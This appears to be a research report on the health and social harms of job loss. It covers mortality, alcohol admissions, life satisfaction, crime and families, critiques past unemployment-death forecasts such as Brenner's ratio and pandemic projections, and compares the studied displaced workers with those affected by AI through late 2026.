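For a specific change in benefits, a forecast's central case should assume no effect on deaths from illness. Raising an American state's maximum benefit by $100 a week might prevent up to a quarter of the extra suicides after job loss, or about 4% of all extra deaths if the mix of causes resembles Denmark's. Benefits could prevent more in a country as violent as Brazil. There, a forecaster could test a 13% reduction in displaced men's total death rate during the first year, but only in an optimistic scenario, because the interval around that figure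 includes zero.

The evidence here does not justify setting r to zero for a country with a generous welfare state, or assuming that such a country would avoid overdose deaths.

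## Are other harms of job loss easier to forecast than deaths?

Some other harms are easier to forecast than deaths. Job loss lowers life satisfaction and raises alcohol-related illness often enough for researchers to measure both effects fairly precisely, while its effect on any single cause of death is usually uncertain. But selection can bias even precise estimates of these harms as much as it biases estimates for deaths, and several of the effects probably change when many other people are out of work too.

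### Why common outcomes are easier to measure

As with deaths in the large register studies, the margin of error depends mostly on d, here the number of displaced workers who experience the outcome. The 95% interval is roughly

estimated ratio × e^(±1.96/√d)

*Alcohol-related morbidity and mortality following involuntary job loss* (Eliason, 2015) measured illness and death in the same workers, so it shows how much d matters. The study covers nearly 190,000 men who lost their jobs when Swedish workplaces closed in the 1990s. Within four years, hospitals had admitted 2,998 of these men with an alcohol-related diagnosis, 18% more than the 2,548 implied by the weighted comparison group. Over the same period, 210 of the men died of alcohol-related causes, 10% more than the expected 190.

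The formula gives intervals of 14% to 22% for admissions and −4% to 26% for deaths, almost identical to those Eliason published. Only the admissions result is clear evidence of harm, because the interval for deaths includes zero.

Life satisfaction is easier still, because everyone in a survey has a score. Scores on the usual scale from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of about 1.7. To have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference, a study needs about 2 × (2.8 × 1.7 / 0.5)² people in each group, or roughly 180. Detecting a 20% rise in mortality among young Finns takes 28,000 displaced men.

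Non-fatal outcomes can be rarer than death. In Denmark, 449 of the displaced men in Browning and Heinesen's study died within four years, but hospitals admitted only 352 for mental illness, so the estimate for mental illness is slightly less precise than the one for all deaths.

A larger sample doesn't remove selection bias either. Before Eliason weighted the data, 0.73% of men at closing workplaces had recently been in hospital for an alcohol use disorder, compared with 0.46% of men elsewhere. Weighting closed this gap, but it would not have closed any difference in heavy drinking that had never led to a hospital stay.

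### Illness and hospital admissions

The table shows results for men in the first four years after a workplace closed.

| Outcome | Displaced men affected | Relative increase (95% interval) | Extra cases per 10,000 men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denmark, admission for mental illness | 352 | 31% (16% to 48%) | 26 |
| Denmark, admission for alcohol-related disease | 202 | 30% (11% to 53%) | 14 |
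| Denmark, admission for circulatory disease | 1,346 | 3% (−2% to 9%) | 13 (not significant) |
| Sweden, admission for alcohol-related disease | 2,998 | 18% (13% to 22%) | 24 |
| Sweden, alcohol-related death | 210 | 10% (−4% to 27%) | 1 (not significant) |

Sweden had more extra alcohol admissions after job loss than Denmark, even though its relative increase was smaller. The Danish study included only men with steady work histories, who rarely had such admissions to begin with. As with deaths, a forecaster should therefore use the relative increase rather than the number of extra cases.

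Some of the increases last. Over 20 years, admissions for mental illness were 20% higher among displaced Danish men. That was 99 extra men admitted per 10,000, almost as many as the 111 extra deaths per 10,000. In Sweden, alcohol-related admissions over 12 years were still 13% higher among displaced men.

Displaced Swedish women also had 16% more alcohol-related hospital admissions over four years. Their alcohol-related deaths rose by 41%, but this estimate rests on only 54 deaths and amounts to about one extra death per 10,000 women. That increase would be too small to detect in the studies that found no rise in women's overall mortality.

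Browning, Danø and Heinesen (2006), in *Job displacement and stress‐related health outcomes*, followed a random 10% of Danish men and found that displacement did not raise hospital admissions for stress-related disease. They calculated that their data could have revealed even quite a small effect. The later Danish study also found no rise in admissions, even though more of its displaced men died of circulatory disease. A forecaster who used admissions as a proxy for deaths would have missed this increase.

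In Austria, Kuhn, Lalive and Zweimüller found that plant closures barely changed total spending on hospitals, drugs and doctors. Spending on antidepressants and on hospital stays for mental illness rose slightly among men but not among women. Payments for sick leave rose sharply, which may reflect benefit rules as well as illness. In Sweden, Eliason and Storrie found no increase in men's hospital admissions for mental illness. So there is reasonable but not unanimous evidence that displacement causes serious mental illness in men.

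### Life satisfaction

Lawes, Hetschko and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Unemployment on Cognitive, Affective, and Eudaimonic Well-Being Facets*, surveyed German workers every month, starting while they still had jobs but were at high risk of losing them. Among those whose employers closed or made mass layoffs, satisfaction with life and with income dropped between the last month of work and the first month of unemployment, and stayed low in the following months. Their day-to-day mood and sense of purpose did not change when they lost their jobs. A forecast of lost wellbeing therefore has to specify the measure, because that choice could determine whether it predicts a clear loss or none.

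Monthly surveys can miss harm that comes before the job loss. *Short-time Work and Unemployment* (Schäper, Wrohlich and Zinn, 2026) used a German survey that has run since 1984 to compare 3,628 people who lost their jobs through dismissal or closure with similar people who did not. The year before the job loss, those who would lose their jobs rated their life satisfaction at 6.74 out of 10, against 7.09 for the others. Less satisfied people may be more likely to lose their jobs, or these workers may have seen the loss coming. If they did see it coming, a study that measures the drop from that year understates the harm. The further fall in satisfaction after the job loss lasted for three yearly surveys.

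Money explains only part of the life satisfaction that people lose when they become unemployed. Friehe and Pfeifer (2025), in *Unemployment's Life-Satisfaction Cost and Loneliness*, found that loneliness accounts for a substantial part of the loss in Germany.

### Does the harm last after people find work?

Researchers disagree about whether unemployment leaves a scar, meaning a loss of wellbeing that persists after re-employment. Rauf (2021), in *Getting a Job, Again*, reconstructed the monthly work histories of prime-age Americans over 17 years. Within two years of starting a new job, the wellbeing of people who had been unemployed had moved back toward the path it would otherwise have followed, and the length of the unemployment spell made no significant difference. Rauf argued that earlier studies had found scars partly because they gave too much weight to the long-term unemployed and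 recorded job changes inaccurately.

In Germany, however, Eberl, Collischon and Wolbring's *Subjective Well-Being Scarring Through Unemployment* (2022) found that life satisfaction was still lower at least five years after re-employment, for both men and women and after both short and long spells of unemployment.

According to Chan and colleagues, the German researchers used the same methods as Rauf, which would suggest a real difference between the countries. But in *Unemployment has a lasting negative effect on mental health* (2022), a summary from the researchers' university, FAU, Eberl gives method as one possible reason for the disagreement. The other is stigma, since Americans are used to hiring and firing, whereas German law protects jobs more strongly and unemployment is more shameful there.

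The stigma explanation is plausible but untested, and other evidence complicates it. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which plant closures raised depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans. Americans may suffer more at first, when losing a job can also mean losing health insurance, but still recover better once they are working again.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Eberl and colleagues found that repeated unemployment causes the lasting harm, and in Rauf's data the pattern of recovery varied somewhat with how stable people's employment was afterward. Neither study found that the length of a spell of unemployment mattered much. The lasting harm may therefore come largely from losing the next job too, which a forecaster can represent by counting later spells of unemployment.

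Zhou and Zou (2022), in *the restorative effect of work after unemployment*, concluded from British evidence that a new job effectively restores wellbeing. However, *I Can't Forget about U* (2024) found that European retirees who had experienced more unemployment during their working lives still had lower wellbeing. People with a lot of past unemployment also tend to have had lower pay and poorer health, so this is weaker evidence of a lasting effect than a study that follows people through a job loss.

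A sensible forecast would include both a version in which the loss fades within two years of re-employment and one in which part of it lasts at least five.

### Crime

Britto, Pinotti and Sampaio linked Brazilian employment records to criminal cases from 2009 to 2017. Workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs were 23% more likely to commit crimes, and the increase was only slightly smaller among sons who lived with them. Young workers and workers with short tenure accounted for the whole effect. The mortality studies mostly cover long-serving men, so a forecast can't assume that the same kind of worker suffers both harms.

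Eligibility for unemployment benefits cancelled the increase in crime, but only while payments lasted. This suggests that a shortage of cash, perhaps together with stress, caused the increase, rather than idle time. In Norway, Rege and colleagues found that criminal charges against displaced young men rose by about 20% in the first year and by less later on. The relative increases in the two countries are similar, although their baseline crime rates are very different. Court records omit unsolved crimes.

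### Couples and children

In the United States, Charles and Stephens found that divorce became more likely after a layoff but not after a plant closure. They suggested that a layoff changes how a spouse judges the partner who lost the job. Selection would also produce this pattern if the people managers chose to dismiss were already more likely to divorce. In Sweden, however, closures do seem to raise the risk of divorce. Eliason (2012) estimated that the risk was 13% higher over 12 years when the husband lost his job in a closure.

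Other effects on families are positive. *Income or Leisure?* found that Germans who were out of work after plant closures became more satisfied with their free time and family life. Schäper and colleagues estimated that fathers spent 44% more time on childcare in the first year after losing a job, while mothers' childcare time did not change systematically.

Estimates of how much a father's job loss harms his children differ. In Canada, Oreopoulos, Page and Stevens found that sons whose fathers lost jobs when firms closed earned about 9% less as adults. Hilger compared American children whose fathers lost jobs before the children reached the usual college age with those whose fathers lost jobs afterward. Family income fell a great deal, but the children's college enrollment and early earnings fell only slightly. Hilger's design protects better against selection because all of the fathers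 eventually lost a job.

In Norway, Rege, Telle and Votruba found that a father's exposure to a plant closure lowered his children's school grades, but only in areas with weak job markets. A mother's exposure raised her children's grades, so no single figure for "harm to children" fits these results.

### What changes when many people are out of work

Part of the psychological harm of unemployment comes from breaking the social norm of working. Chan and colleagues describe a German study of unemployed people who reached retirement age. Their income and daily routine hardly changed, but their life satisfaction rose significantly, presumably because people don't expect retirees to work. In a British study, unemployment did less psychological damage when a person's partner, other adults in the household, or people of the same sex in the region were out of work too.

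Stigma could therefore weaken if AI made joblessness common. But the evidence comes from ordinary differences in local unemployment, and applying it to an economy in which a third of adults have no work is a large extrapolation. Retirees also have an accepted status that jobless 40-year-olds might not gain. The stigma would probably persist if AI displaced only some groups of workers.

Even if stigma weakened, the total harm could grow. Suppose losing a job lowers life satisfaction by 0.6 points when 5% of workers are unemployed, so the average loss across the workforce is 0.03 points. If unemployment rose to 20% and the loss per person halved, the average would double to 0.06. The loss per person would have to fall by three-quarters just to keep the total constant.

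High unemployment also affects people who still have jobs. In *New measures of the costs of unemployment*, Helliwell and Huang (2011) used two large American surveys and found that, for unemployed people, the other costs of unemployment were several times as large as the cost of lost income. The indirect effect on the whole population was 15 times as large. Places with high unemployment have other problems that could inflate that figure, but it suggests that a forecast limited to displaced workers may leave out most of the loss in wellbeing. Job insecurity is a likely reason employed people are affected, and AI could cause this kind of harm without displacing anyone. Lawes and colleagues cite a finding that employed people at high risk of losing their jobs are less satisfied than unemployed people who expect to find work soon.

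Children show a similar pattern. Ananat and colleagues found that when job losses affected 1% of a US state's working-age population, eighth-grade math scores fell by 0.076 standard deviations across the state. If only the 1 or 2% of children whose parents lost work had done worse, their scores would have had to fall by 4 to 8 standard deviations each, which is impossible. Either the harm spreads to other children, or something else in those states lowered scores.

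The remaining harms need separate assumptions. Divorce might rise less in a general wave of layoffs, since a spouse would have less reason to blame the person who lost the job. The Brazilian results give no reason to expect crime to rise less, because the increase in Brazil seems to depend on stress and a shortage of cash.

Recovery would also be slower, because the American and British studies found that wellbeing returns after people get a new job, and new jobs are hard to find when many people are looking. If AI permanently reduced the number of jobs, many displaced workers would never return to work, which is where the studies of scars begin. A forecaster who expects this should apply the full loss of life satisfaction to every year without work, since the German data show no sign of adaptation in the first months and unemployment does not seem to hurt less as it goes on.

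## How accurate were earlier forecasts of deaths from unemployment?

Earlier forecasts of deaths from unemployment were not very accurate. Since the 1970s, forecasters have multiplied a rise in unemployment by a fixed number of deaths per percentage point. Where the results can be checked, deaths either did not rise as forecast or rose mostly for other reasons. The best-known ratio, about 40,000 American deaths per point, comes from a statistical model in which economists found serious flaws in the 1980s. At least one widely shared kind of AI forecast still uses that ratio.

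### Brenner's ratio

M. Harvey Brenner, a public health researcher at Johns Hopkins University, set out the ratio in a 1976 report for the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress. He used yearly figures for the whole country from 1940 to 1973 and related the death rate M in each year t to the unemployment rate U in that year and the five years before it:

M_t = a + b₀U_t + b₁U_{t−1} + … + b₅U_{t−5} + income and inflation terms

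The lags allow for illnesses that take years to kill. The sum of the six b coefficients is the total effect of one extra point of unemployment, which Brenner put at 1.9% of a year's deaths, or 36,887 people. He attributed more than half of these deaths to heart and circulatory disease. He estimated that suicides rose by 4.1% and homicides by 5.7%, but these increases made up fewer than 1,600 of the deaths.

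The total of 36,887 deaths can be read in two ways, depending on how long the rise in unemployment lasts. If unemployment rises by a point for one year and then falls back, 36,887 is the number of extra deaths over six years. If the rise is permanent, it is the number of extra deaths per year, but only from the sixth year on. If the effect were the same size in each of the six years, a permanent rise would cause about 6,100 deaths in the first year and 129,000 over the first six. Popular versions of the figure usually leave out the timing. In *The Big Short*, a 2015 film about the financial crisis, a character says that 40,000 people die for every point that unemployment goes up.

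*Health and Other Effects of Unemployment* (1980), the record of a U.S. Senate hearing that July, lists Brenner as a witness. He was still making projections for each extra percentage point of unemployment when ReachMD, a broadcaster for doctors, interviewed him during a later recession. Common Dreams (2009) cited him on mental hospital admissions and lost health insurance. ZNetwork, a left-wing news site, gives 47,000 deaths for each point "sustained over six years". That is 1.9% of the 2.5 million Americans who died in 2010, so the figure appears to be the 1976 ratio applied to a larger population.

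### What the critics found

Death rates and unemployment both drift over decades, and two drifting series often appear related when they are not. In 1974 the economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold generated pairs of unrelated, randomly drifting series, and a standard test showed a significant relationship in about three quarters of them. Brenner's analysis could have the same problem, because it used 34 yearly observations from a period that began with high unemployment and ended with antibiotics and better heart care.

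Brenner's 1979 analysis in *The Lancet* linked unemployment to mortality in England and Wales for 1936–76. But unemployment fell sharply as Britain rearmed and went to war, in the same years that the first effective drugs against bacterial infection arrived, so the two effects on mortality are hard to separate. When Gravelle, Hutchinson and Stern re-estimated his model in 1981 with corrected data and different sets of years, the relationship between unemployment and mortality did not hold up.

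The lags are another source of error. Joseph Eyer pointed out in 1977 that American death rates had tended to peak in booms. Postwar business cycles lasted around four or five years, so a boom usually came two or three years after a slump. A model with lags of up to five years can therefore attribute deaths during the boom to the slump before it.

*Time series analysis of the relationship between unemployment and mortality* (Wagstaff, 1985) surveyed attempts to replicate Brenner's work and concluded that his analyses were not convincing evidence. Gerdtham and Ruhm list studies that corrected the technical problems and found no consistent relationship. Results varied by country, period and outcome, and health often got worse when unemployment fell. A later analysis of American data for 1948–96, which allowed for drift in the series, found that higher unemployment lowered mortality.

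Brenner disagreed, arguing that a fair test has to control for long-run economic growth and for habits such as smoking and drinking. He published new models of Scotland and of groups of industrialized countries with these controls. In 2005 he used a century of American data to argue that growth drives the long decline in death rates and that unemployment raises death rates after a delay. He therefore attributed deaths during a boom to the previous slump.

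Brenner was probably right that economic growth lengthens lives over the long run, but that doesn't support a figure for deaths per point of unemployment. If his ratio held, the American areas that the Great Recession hit harder should have had death rates about 1.9% higher for each extra point of unemployment, once the lags had passed. Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues found that death rates in those areas were 0.58% lower per point in 2010–16, with an interval of about −1.2% to +0.1%. That comparison could miss nationwide harm, but it was a fair test for delayed deaths, and the predicted increase didn't appear in it.

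### The ratio in an AI forecast

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, apparently from about June 2024, applies the ratio to AI. Its author estimates a 30–50% chance that advanced AI will cause sustained unemployment of 20% or more within 20 years, and 37,000 to 48,000 extra US deaths for each percentage point of unemployment, or 1.9% to 2.2% of all deaths. From this, the author calculates that 20% unemployment would cause more than a million extra American deaths a year, and that more than 100 million people would die worldwide if global unemployment stayed above 30% for more than a few years.

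The post credits the million to "reasonably conservative models" without naming them, but simple multiplication comes close. US unemployment was about 4% in mid-2024, so reaching 20% means 16 more points:

- 16 points × 37,000 to 48,000 deaths = about 590,000 to 770,000
- 16 points × 1.9% to 2.2% of today's 3.1 million deaths = about 940,000 to 1.1 million
- 20 points × 48,000 deaths = 960,000

The first line uses the post's death counts and falls well short of a million. The second reaches a million because many more Americans die each year now than in the 1970s. The third comes close, but only by treating the whole 20% as new unemployment.

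If world unemployment rose from 5% to 30% and each percentage point raised deaths by 2%, deaths would rise by half. About 62 million people die each year, so that would be 31 million extra deaths a year, passing 100 million in the fourth year.

The multiplication is roughly right, but most of its inputs are wrong. The range of 37,000 to 48,000 probably reflects population growth more than agreement between independent studies, because the lower figure is Brenner's from 1976 and the upper one is almost the same as ZNetwork's 47,000. Another of the post's references, Voss (2004), appears to be a study of unemployed Swedish twins, and a study of individuals can't provide a national ratio.

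The post's timing is also wrong. It forecasts a million annual deaths within a year of unemployment reaching 20%, but Brenner's model spreads the effect over six years. If the coefficients were equal, only a sixth of the effect would come in the first year.

The post also argues that official figures understate unemployment and that forecasts should use a broader measure, including people who have given up looking for work. It says the official rate counts only people who receive benefits, but the rate comes from a household survey and covers anyone without a job who has recently looked for one. Brenner based his ratio on the official rate. Applying it to a broader measure gives a larger rise in unemployment, without any evidence that the deaths per point stay the same.

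Forecasting deaths at 20% unemployment means extrapolating further beyond the data. In Brenner's American data, unemployment was above 7% only in 1940 and 1941. The effect per person would probably change too. The Finnish studies suggested that people who are out of work when jobs are plentiful are more likely to have health or other problems already. Griffin (1993), a review of unemployment and health, also discusses this. A death rate measured among the unemployed at 4% unemployment would therefore overstate the risk at 20%.

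US unemployment rose from about 3% in 1929 to about 25% in 1933, which at Brenner's ratio should eventually have raised deaths by about 40%. Over those years the death rate fell from 11.9 per 1,000 to 10.7. José Tapia Granados and Ana Diez Roux reported in 2009 that mortality fell at almost every age in the Depression, although suicides rose. Some of the fall was a return to normal after a flu epidemic in 1929. Brenner could also argue that the extra deaths came later, but an increase anywhere near 40% would be unmistakable in the later death rates.

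The formula for displaced workers gives much lower estimates. A 16-point rise in unemployment would mean about 27 million more unemployed Americans. At a baseline of 4 deaths per 1,000, about 108,000 of them would die in a year anyway. The 36% increase found in Denmark would add 39,000 deaths, and a doubled death rate, as in the first years after the Pennsylvania layoffs, would add 108,000. Both estimates are large, but the post's million is roughly 10 to 25 times as high. The two estimates leave out people who lost a job and found another, and any effects on the rest of the population.

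The size of the death estimate matters because the post uses it to rank risks. Its author compares a 50% chance of 50 million deaths in the near term with a 0.5% chance of 5 billion later on, and concludes that they deserve equal attention because both come to 25 million expected deaths. If the 50 million figure is ten times too high, the near-term risk falls to 2.5 million expected deaths, a tenth of the later one. The post's other argument, that mass unemployment would weaken the institutions that have to respond to dangerous AI, doesn't depend on the death estimate.

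### Forecasts from the pandemic

In spring 2020 unemployment rose faster than at any time on record, and several groups estimated how many people it would kill.

| Forecast | Method | Predicted extra deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kawohl and Nordt, worldwide | Link between unemployment and suicide in 63 countries, 2000–11 | 2,135 to 9,570 suicides a year |
| McIntyre and Lee, Canada | 1% more suicides per extra point of unemployment | 418 to 2,114 suicides in 2020–21 |
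| Well Being Trust, United States | 1% to 1.6% more deaths of despair per extra point | 27,644 to 154,037 over ten years, with a headline figure of 75,000 |
| Bianchi, Bianchi and Song, United States | National yearly series of unemployment and mortality | 890,000 from all causes over 15 years |

Forecasts that suicides would rise during the pandemic were wrong. Jane Pirkis and colleagues compared suicide counts from 21 mostly high-income countries for April to July 2020 with earlier trends. They found no significant increase in any country and a decrease in 12 countries or regions. A follow-up covering 33 countries and up to 15 months found that suicides in most places were no higher than expected.

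Kawohl and Nordt's worst case was a rise of 0.7 percentage points in global unemployment, but the International Labour Organization later estimated the 2020 rise at about 1.1 points. At Kawohl and Nordt's ratio of extra suicides to unemployment, that would mean roughly 15,000 extra suicides. Many countries don't register suicides reliably, so there is no reliable worldwide count to compare this with.

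McIntyre, Lee and colleagues checked their forecast that suicides in Canada would rise during the pandemic. They reported in 2021 that the suicide rate had instead dropped by about a third in the first year. Later counts show a smaller fall, but not a rise, because coroners take a long time to rule on some deaths. The researchers concluded that reducing financial and housing insecurity should be part of suicide prevention.

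Japan is an exception. Suicides there rose by 4.5% in 2020, the first increase in 11 years, and the rise was among women. Japanese unemployment rose by only 0.4 percentage points. If each point raises suicides by 1%, unemployment would explain less than a tenth of the increase.

The American figures, from official counts, are the most instructive:

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
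| Unemployment rate | 3.7% | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| Suicides | 47,511 | 45,979 | 48,183 |
| Drug overdose deaths | 70,630 | 91,799 | 106,699 |
| Deaths directly caused by alcohol | 39,043 | 49,061 | 54,258 |

At 1% per point, suicides should have risen by about 2,100 in 2020. They fell by about 1,500.

Compared with 2019, deaths in the three categories were about 82,000 higher over 2020 and 2021 together, which is more than the headline forecast for the whole decade from the Well Being Trust, a mental health foundation. Even the foundation's highest ratio, a 1.6% rise in deaths per percentage point of unemployment, implies only about 15,000 deaths from the unemployment that occurred. Either the other 67,000 had other causes or the ratio was several times too low. Overdose deaths point strongly to other causes, because they reached 107,941 in 2022, when unemployment was back to 3.6%. Fentanyl was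 spreading, and the pandemic had cut people off from treatment and company. Isolation and disrupted care probably also contributed to the rise in alcohol deaths.

Bianchi, Bianchi and Song's forecast runs to 2035, so it's too early to judge its accuracy. They used a vector autoregression, in which each year's unemployment and mortality depend on past values of both. Their model is more careful than Brenner's because it allows bad health to affect unemployment, but it still relies on one country's history. It treats the 2020 rise in unemployment as a very large version of an ordinary one, and ordinary rises fade slowly. The American rate took six years to return to 5% after its 2009 peak, but only about a year and a half after April 2020.

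The provisional US death rate for 2025 was about 4% below that of 2019. The forecast could still be right, because it compares deaths with a world without the shock. Covid-19 also killed more than a million Americans, many of them already frail, so it is very hard to say what the death rate would otherwise have been.

### Why 2020 was a poor test

Governments replaced much of the lost income. From April to July 2020, the US added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, and Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated that about three-quarters of eligible workers could get more from benefits than they had earned. The poverty rate fell from 11.8% to about 9% by the Census Bureau measure that counts such payments. Hill and colleagues' study of earlier layoffs suggests that higher benefits prevent some suicides, so the income support may partly explain why suicides didn't rise.

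In April 2020, 78% of unemployed Americans said their layoff was temporary, so most weren't displaced in the usual sense. They had jobs to return to, and everyone knew why they were at home, so they had little reason to feel ashamed. Lockdowns may also have prevented some suicides because families were together more and could intervene, although isolation increased the risk.

The pandemic therefore doesn't show that unemployment is harmless or justify setting r to zero. A long AI slump with ordinary benefits and no prospect of being recalled to work would lack most of what protected people in 2020. But the pandemic does rule out a fixed number of suicides per point of unemployment that holds whatever governments do. The ratio was unstable even before the pandemic, since suicides rose with unemployment in Ruhm's 1972–91 data but fell in the areas the Great Recession hit harder.

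### A forecast from a plant-closure study

One earlier forecast used much better evidence, death rates from Eliason and Storrie's study of Swedish plant closures. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified processed meat as a cause of cancer. In *Communicating Risk Regarding Food Consumption*, Zec, Minto and colleagues (2019) asked whether the warning could cause deaths by putting meat workers out of work. They estimated that 27 deaths over four years would be attributable to job loss if 0.1% of jobs in Europe's processed-meat industry disappeared, and 272 if 1% did.

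The 27 deaths include those that would have occurred without job loss. Eliason and Storrie's Swedish study found a 44% increase in mortality for men, so 100 of every 144 deaths among displaced men would have occurred anyway. About 8 of the 27 are therefore excess deaths, or fewer if some of the workers are women, for whom the study found no increase.

Even the estimate of 27 deaths looks too high. Zec and colleagues put employment in the European meat industry at 1 million, with 54.2% in processed meat, so losing 0.1% of processed-meat jobs would affect about 540 workers. Twenty-seven deaths within four years would be 5% of them, but 1.4% of displaced men in Denmark died in that time. With the Danish baseline and the Swedish increase in mortality, 540 job losses would cause two or three extra deaths, about a tenth of the published figure.

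The published intervals don't reflect any of these problems. The 95% interval is 17 to 38 deaths for 0.1% of jobs and exactly ten times as wide for 1%, but chance variation should widen only about threefold when the number of workers grows tenfold. For suicide, the interval runs from −9 to 12, though the expected number of suicides can't be negative.

Zec and colleagues then compare the 27 deaths with the 406 cases of bowel cancer that would be avoided if 1% of heavy meat eaters cut back. The cancer figure is cases per year and the job-loss figure is deaths over four years, so the two can't be compared directly. They also took the 0.1% from a study of tobacco taxes in China rather than estimating it for a fall in meat eating, and they don't allow for new jobs at the companies that make whatever people eat instead.

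### Mistakes that recur

The forecasts from Brenner's followers, the Effective Altruism Forum post and the meat study were all based on misinterpreted numbers. A six-year total was treated as a yearly one, a level of unemployment as a rise, or all deaths as excess deaths. Counting all deaths as excess deaths more than tripled the meat estimate, and ignoring the lags multiplies the first year's deaths by about six. In these cases the errors made the forecast more alarming. That may be a coincidence, but alarming figures also spread further, and people repeat them without checking.

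The Well Being Trust varied how fast the economy would recover and how many deaths each percentage point of unemployment would cause, but every combination assumed that unemployment increases deaths, as did McIntyre and Lee's two scenarios. These ranges were too narrow. If they had allowed for no effect or for fewer deaths, they would have included the actual number of suicides in 2020. The recession research available at the time gave good reason to allow for fewer deaths from all causes, but less reason to allow for fewer suicides.

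A forecast of total deaths can also be close for the wrong reasons, as the American overdose figures show, so a match with the total is weak evidence that the method works. A more informative test, which none of these forecasters ran, would be to forecast deaths among a specific group of displaced workers, such as everyone at a plant that is about to close, and then follow them and a comparison group in death registers. In a country with good registers, and with enough plants, the result would be available within about four years.

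## How closely does AI displacement resemble the job losses that were studied?

So far, AI displacement does not very closely resemble the job losses that were studied. The mortality studies mostly followed men who lost steady jobs. As of late 2026, the clearest change that researchers have linked to AI is that employers hire fewer young people for office work. If AI causes layoffs on a moderate scale, past estimates are a rough guide to the deaths that would follow, but no study covers a change that removes work across a whole economy.

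### What AI had done to jobs by late 2026

The Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* in November 2026 with RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. According to Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), the report estimates that the US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had followed its 2005–19 path. Since April 2023, white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers write that employers never hired the missing workers, rather than laying them off. They caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

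Less than half of the gap is an actual fall in employment. The other 800,000 or so are jobs that would exist if earlier growth had continued, and that number depends on which years set the trend. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) gives a shortfall of 2.3 million in office sectors, measured against the 2010–19 pattern. The two counts may not cover exactly the same jobs, but a trend that starts after the Great Recession is also likely to be steeper, which would make the shortfall larger. According to *Missing Workers and Missing Jobs Since the Pandemic*, the same problem inflated an earlier estimate that total US payrolls were more than five million jobs short. Part of the growth before the pandemic came from falling unemployment, which could not have continued indefinitely.

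Employers have blamed AI for only a small share of announced layoffs. Kandasamy (2026), in *GAGI*, tabulates announcements collected by the consulting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas in which employers cited AI: 4,247 job cuts in 2023, 12,742 in 2024, 54,836 in 2025 and 27,645 in the first three months of 2026. Together these were about 3.4% of all cuts announced over this period, but the share in early 2026 was 12.7%. Some employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and others may prefer not to mention AI's role.

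The strongest evidence of AI displacement concerns people in their early twenties. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used US records that link workers to employers. In the fifth of industry-and-state combinations most exposed to AI, employment of 22–24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, cite an August 2026 revision of a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which puts the employment gap at 19% for 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations.

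AI may not have caused all of this. Tucker estimates that interest rates could account for up to a quarter of the decline, and some of the trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic. In Denmark, young people's employment also fell, but not especially in workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI. Meng and Chen add that similar gaps opened during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09.

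*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) used unemployment insurance claims up to October 2025 to estimate the risk that workers in each broad occupation were claiming benefits. In AI-exposed occupations such as computing, that risk started rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT launched, and leveled off after the launch. The risk also followed the Federal Reserve's interest rate. After accounting for the interest rate, the paper found that exposure to AI after the launch explained almost nothing more.

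These findings conflict less than they seem to, because benefit claims measure job loss and new graduates who have never worked usually can't claim. Exposed workers may therefore have lost few jobs to AI by 2025 while new entrants found it harder to get hired. Frank and colleagues also found that graduates from 2021 onward were already entering exposed jobs at lower rates before ChatGPT existed, which counts against the AI explanation. But Tucker found that exposed industries were not unusually sensitive to interest rates, which counts against the rival explanation. Most of these data end in 2025, before the much more capable AI agents of 2026, so they could miss the start of a larger effect.

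Several other studies have found no clear difference in employment between more and less exposed occupations. Meng and Chen asked how much displacement could have occurred without those studies detecting it. American workers used generative AI for 4.1–6.3% of their working hours between late 2024 and mid-2026, and they reported saving 1.4–2.2% of their hours. If firms had cut jobs to match every hour saved, employment would have fallen by about 0.36% for each 1% of work time spent using AI. Meng and Chen re-estimated one of the null results, by the Budget Lab at Yale, and found it compatible with a fall of up to 0.39%, so it does not rule out displacement on that scale.

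The null result is therefore consistent with no job losses, but also with firms having turned all of the saved time into job cuts. With roughly 160 million Americans in work, the second case would mean about 2.2–3.5 million fewer jobs. The calculation assumes, among other things, that all occupations respond to AI in the same way and that AI use is proportional to measured exposure. It shows that the null studies can't rule out losses of this size, but it doesn't estimate how many jobs AI has taken.

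### How the workers compare

The table compares the workers in the mortality studies with those whom AI affects now or is likely to affect soon. The last column gives a judgment about what happens if a forecaster uses the studies' relative increase in mortality, r, without adjusting it.

| Feature | Mortality studies | AI displacement | Borrowed r is probably |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | Mostly 25 to 59 | So far mostly 22 to 25 | Unclear |
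| Sex | Mostly men | Mixed, with many women in clerical work | Too high for women |
| Education | Few graduates where researchers report it | Graduates now, perhaps clerks and sales staff later | Too high for graduates |
| Tenure | Often several years | None for new entrants | Too high |
| Savings | Little evidence | Little evidence | Unclear |
| Industry | Often manufacturing | Finance, insurance, information, office support | Too high |
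| Place | A steel state, or whole countries | Often large cities | Too high, if other employers are hiring |
| Similar work | Often available elsewhere | May disappear at every employer | Too low |
| Output | Often falling | Probably rising | Unclear |

Age matters mainly because younger people have a lower baseline death rate. *Socio-Economic Decline and Death* (Schwandt and von Wachter, 2020) reports that among Americans born between 1960 and 1967, about 12 per 10,000 died each year at ages 19–25, compared with 31 at ages 46–49. The same relative increase therefore causes well under half as many deaths at the younger ages. The causes of death also differ. About two-thirds of the deaths at 19–25 were from accidents, violence and other external causes, whereas most of the extra deaths among displaced Danish men were from circulatory disease. An increase driven by circulatory disease in 50-year-old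 men may not apply to 23-year-olds at all.

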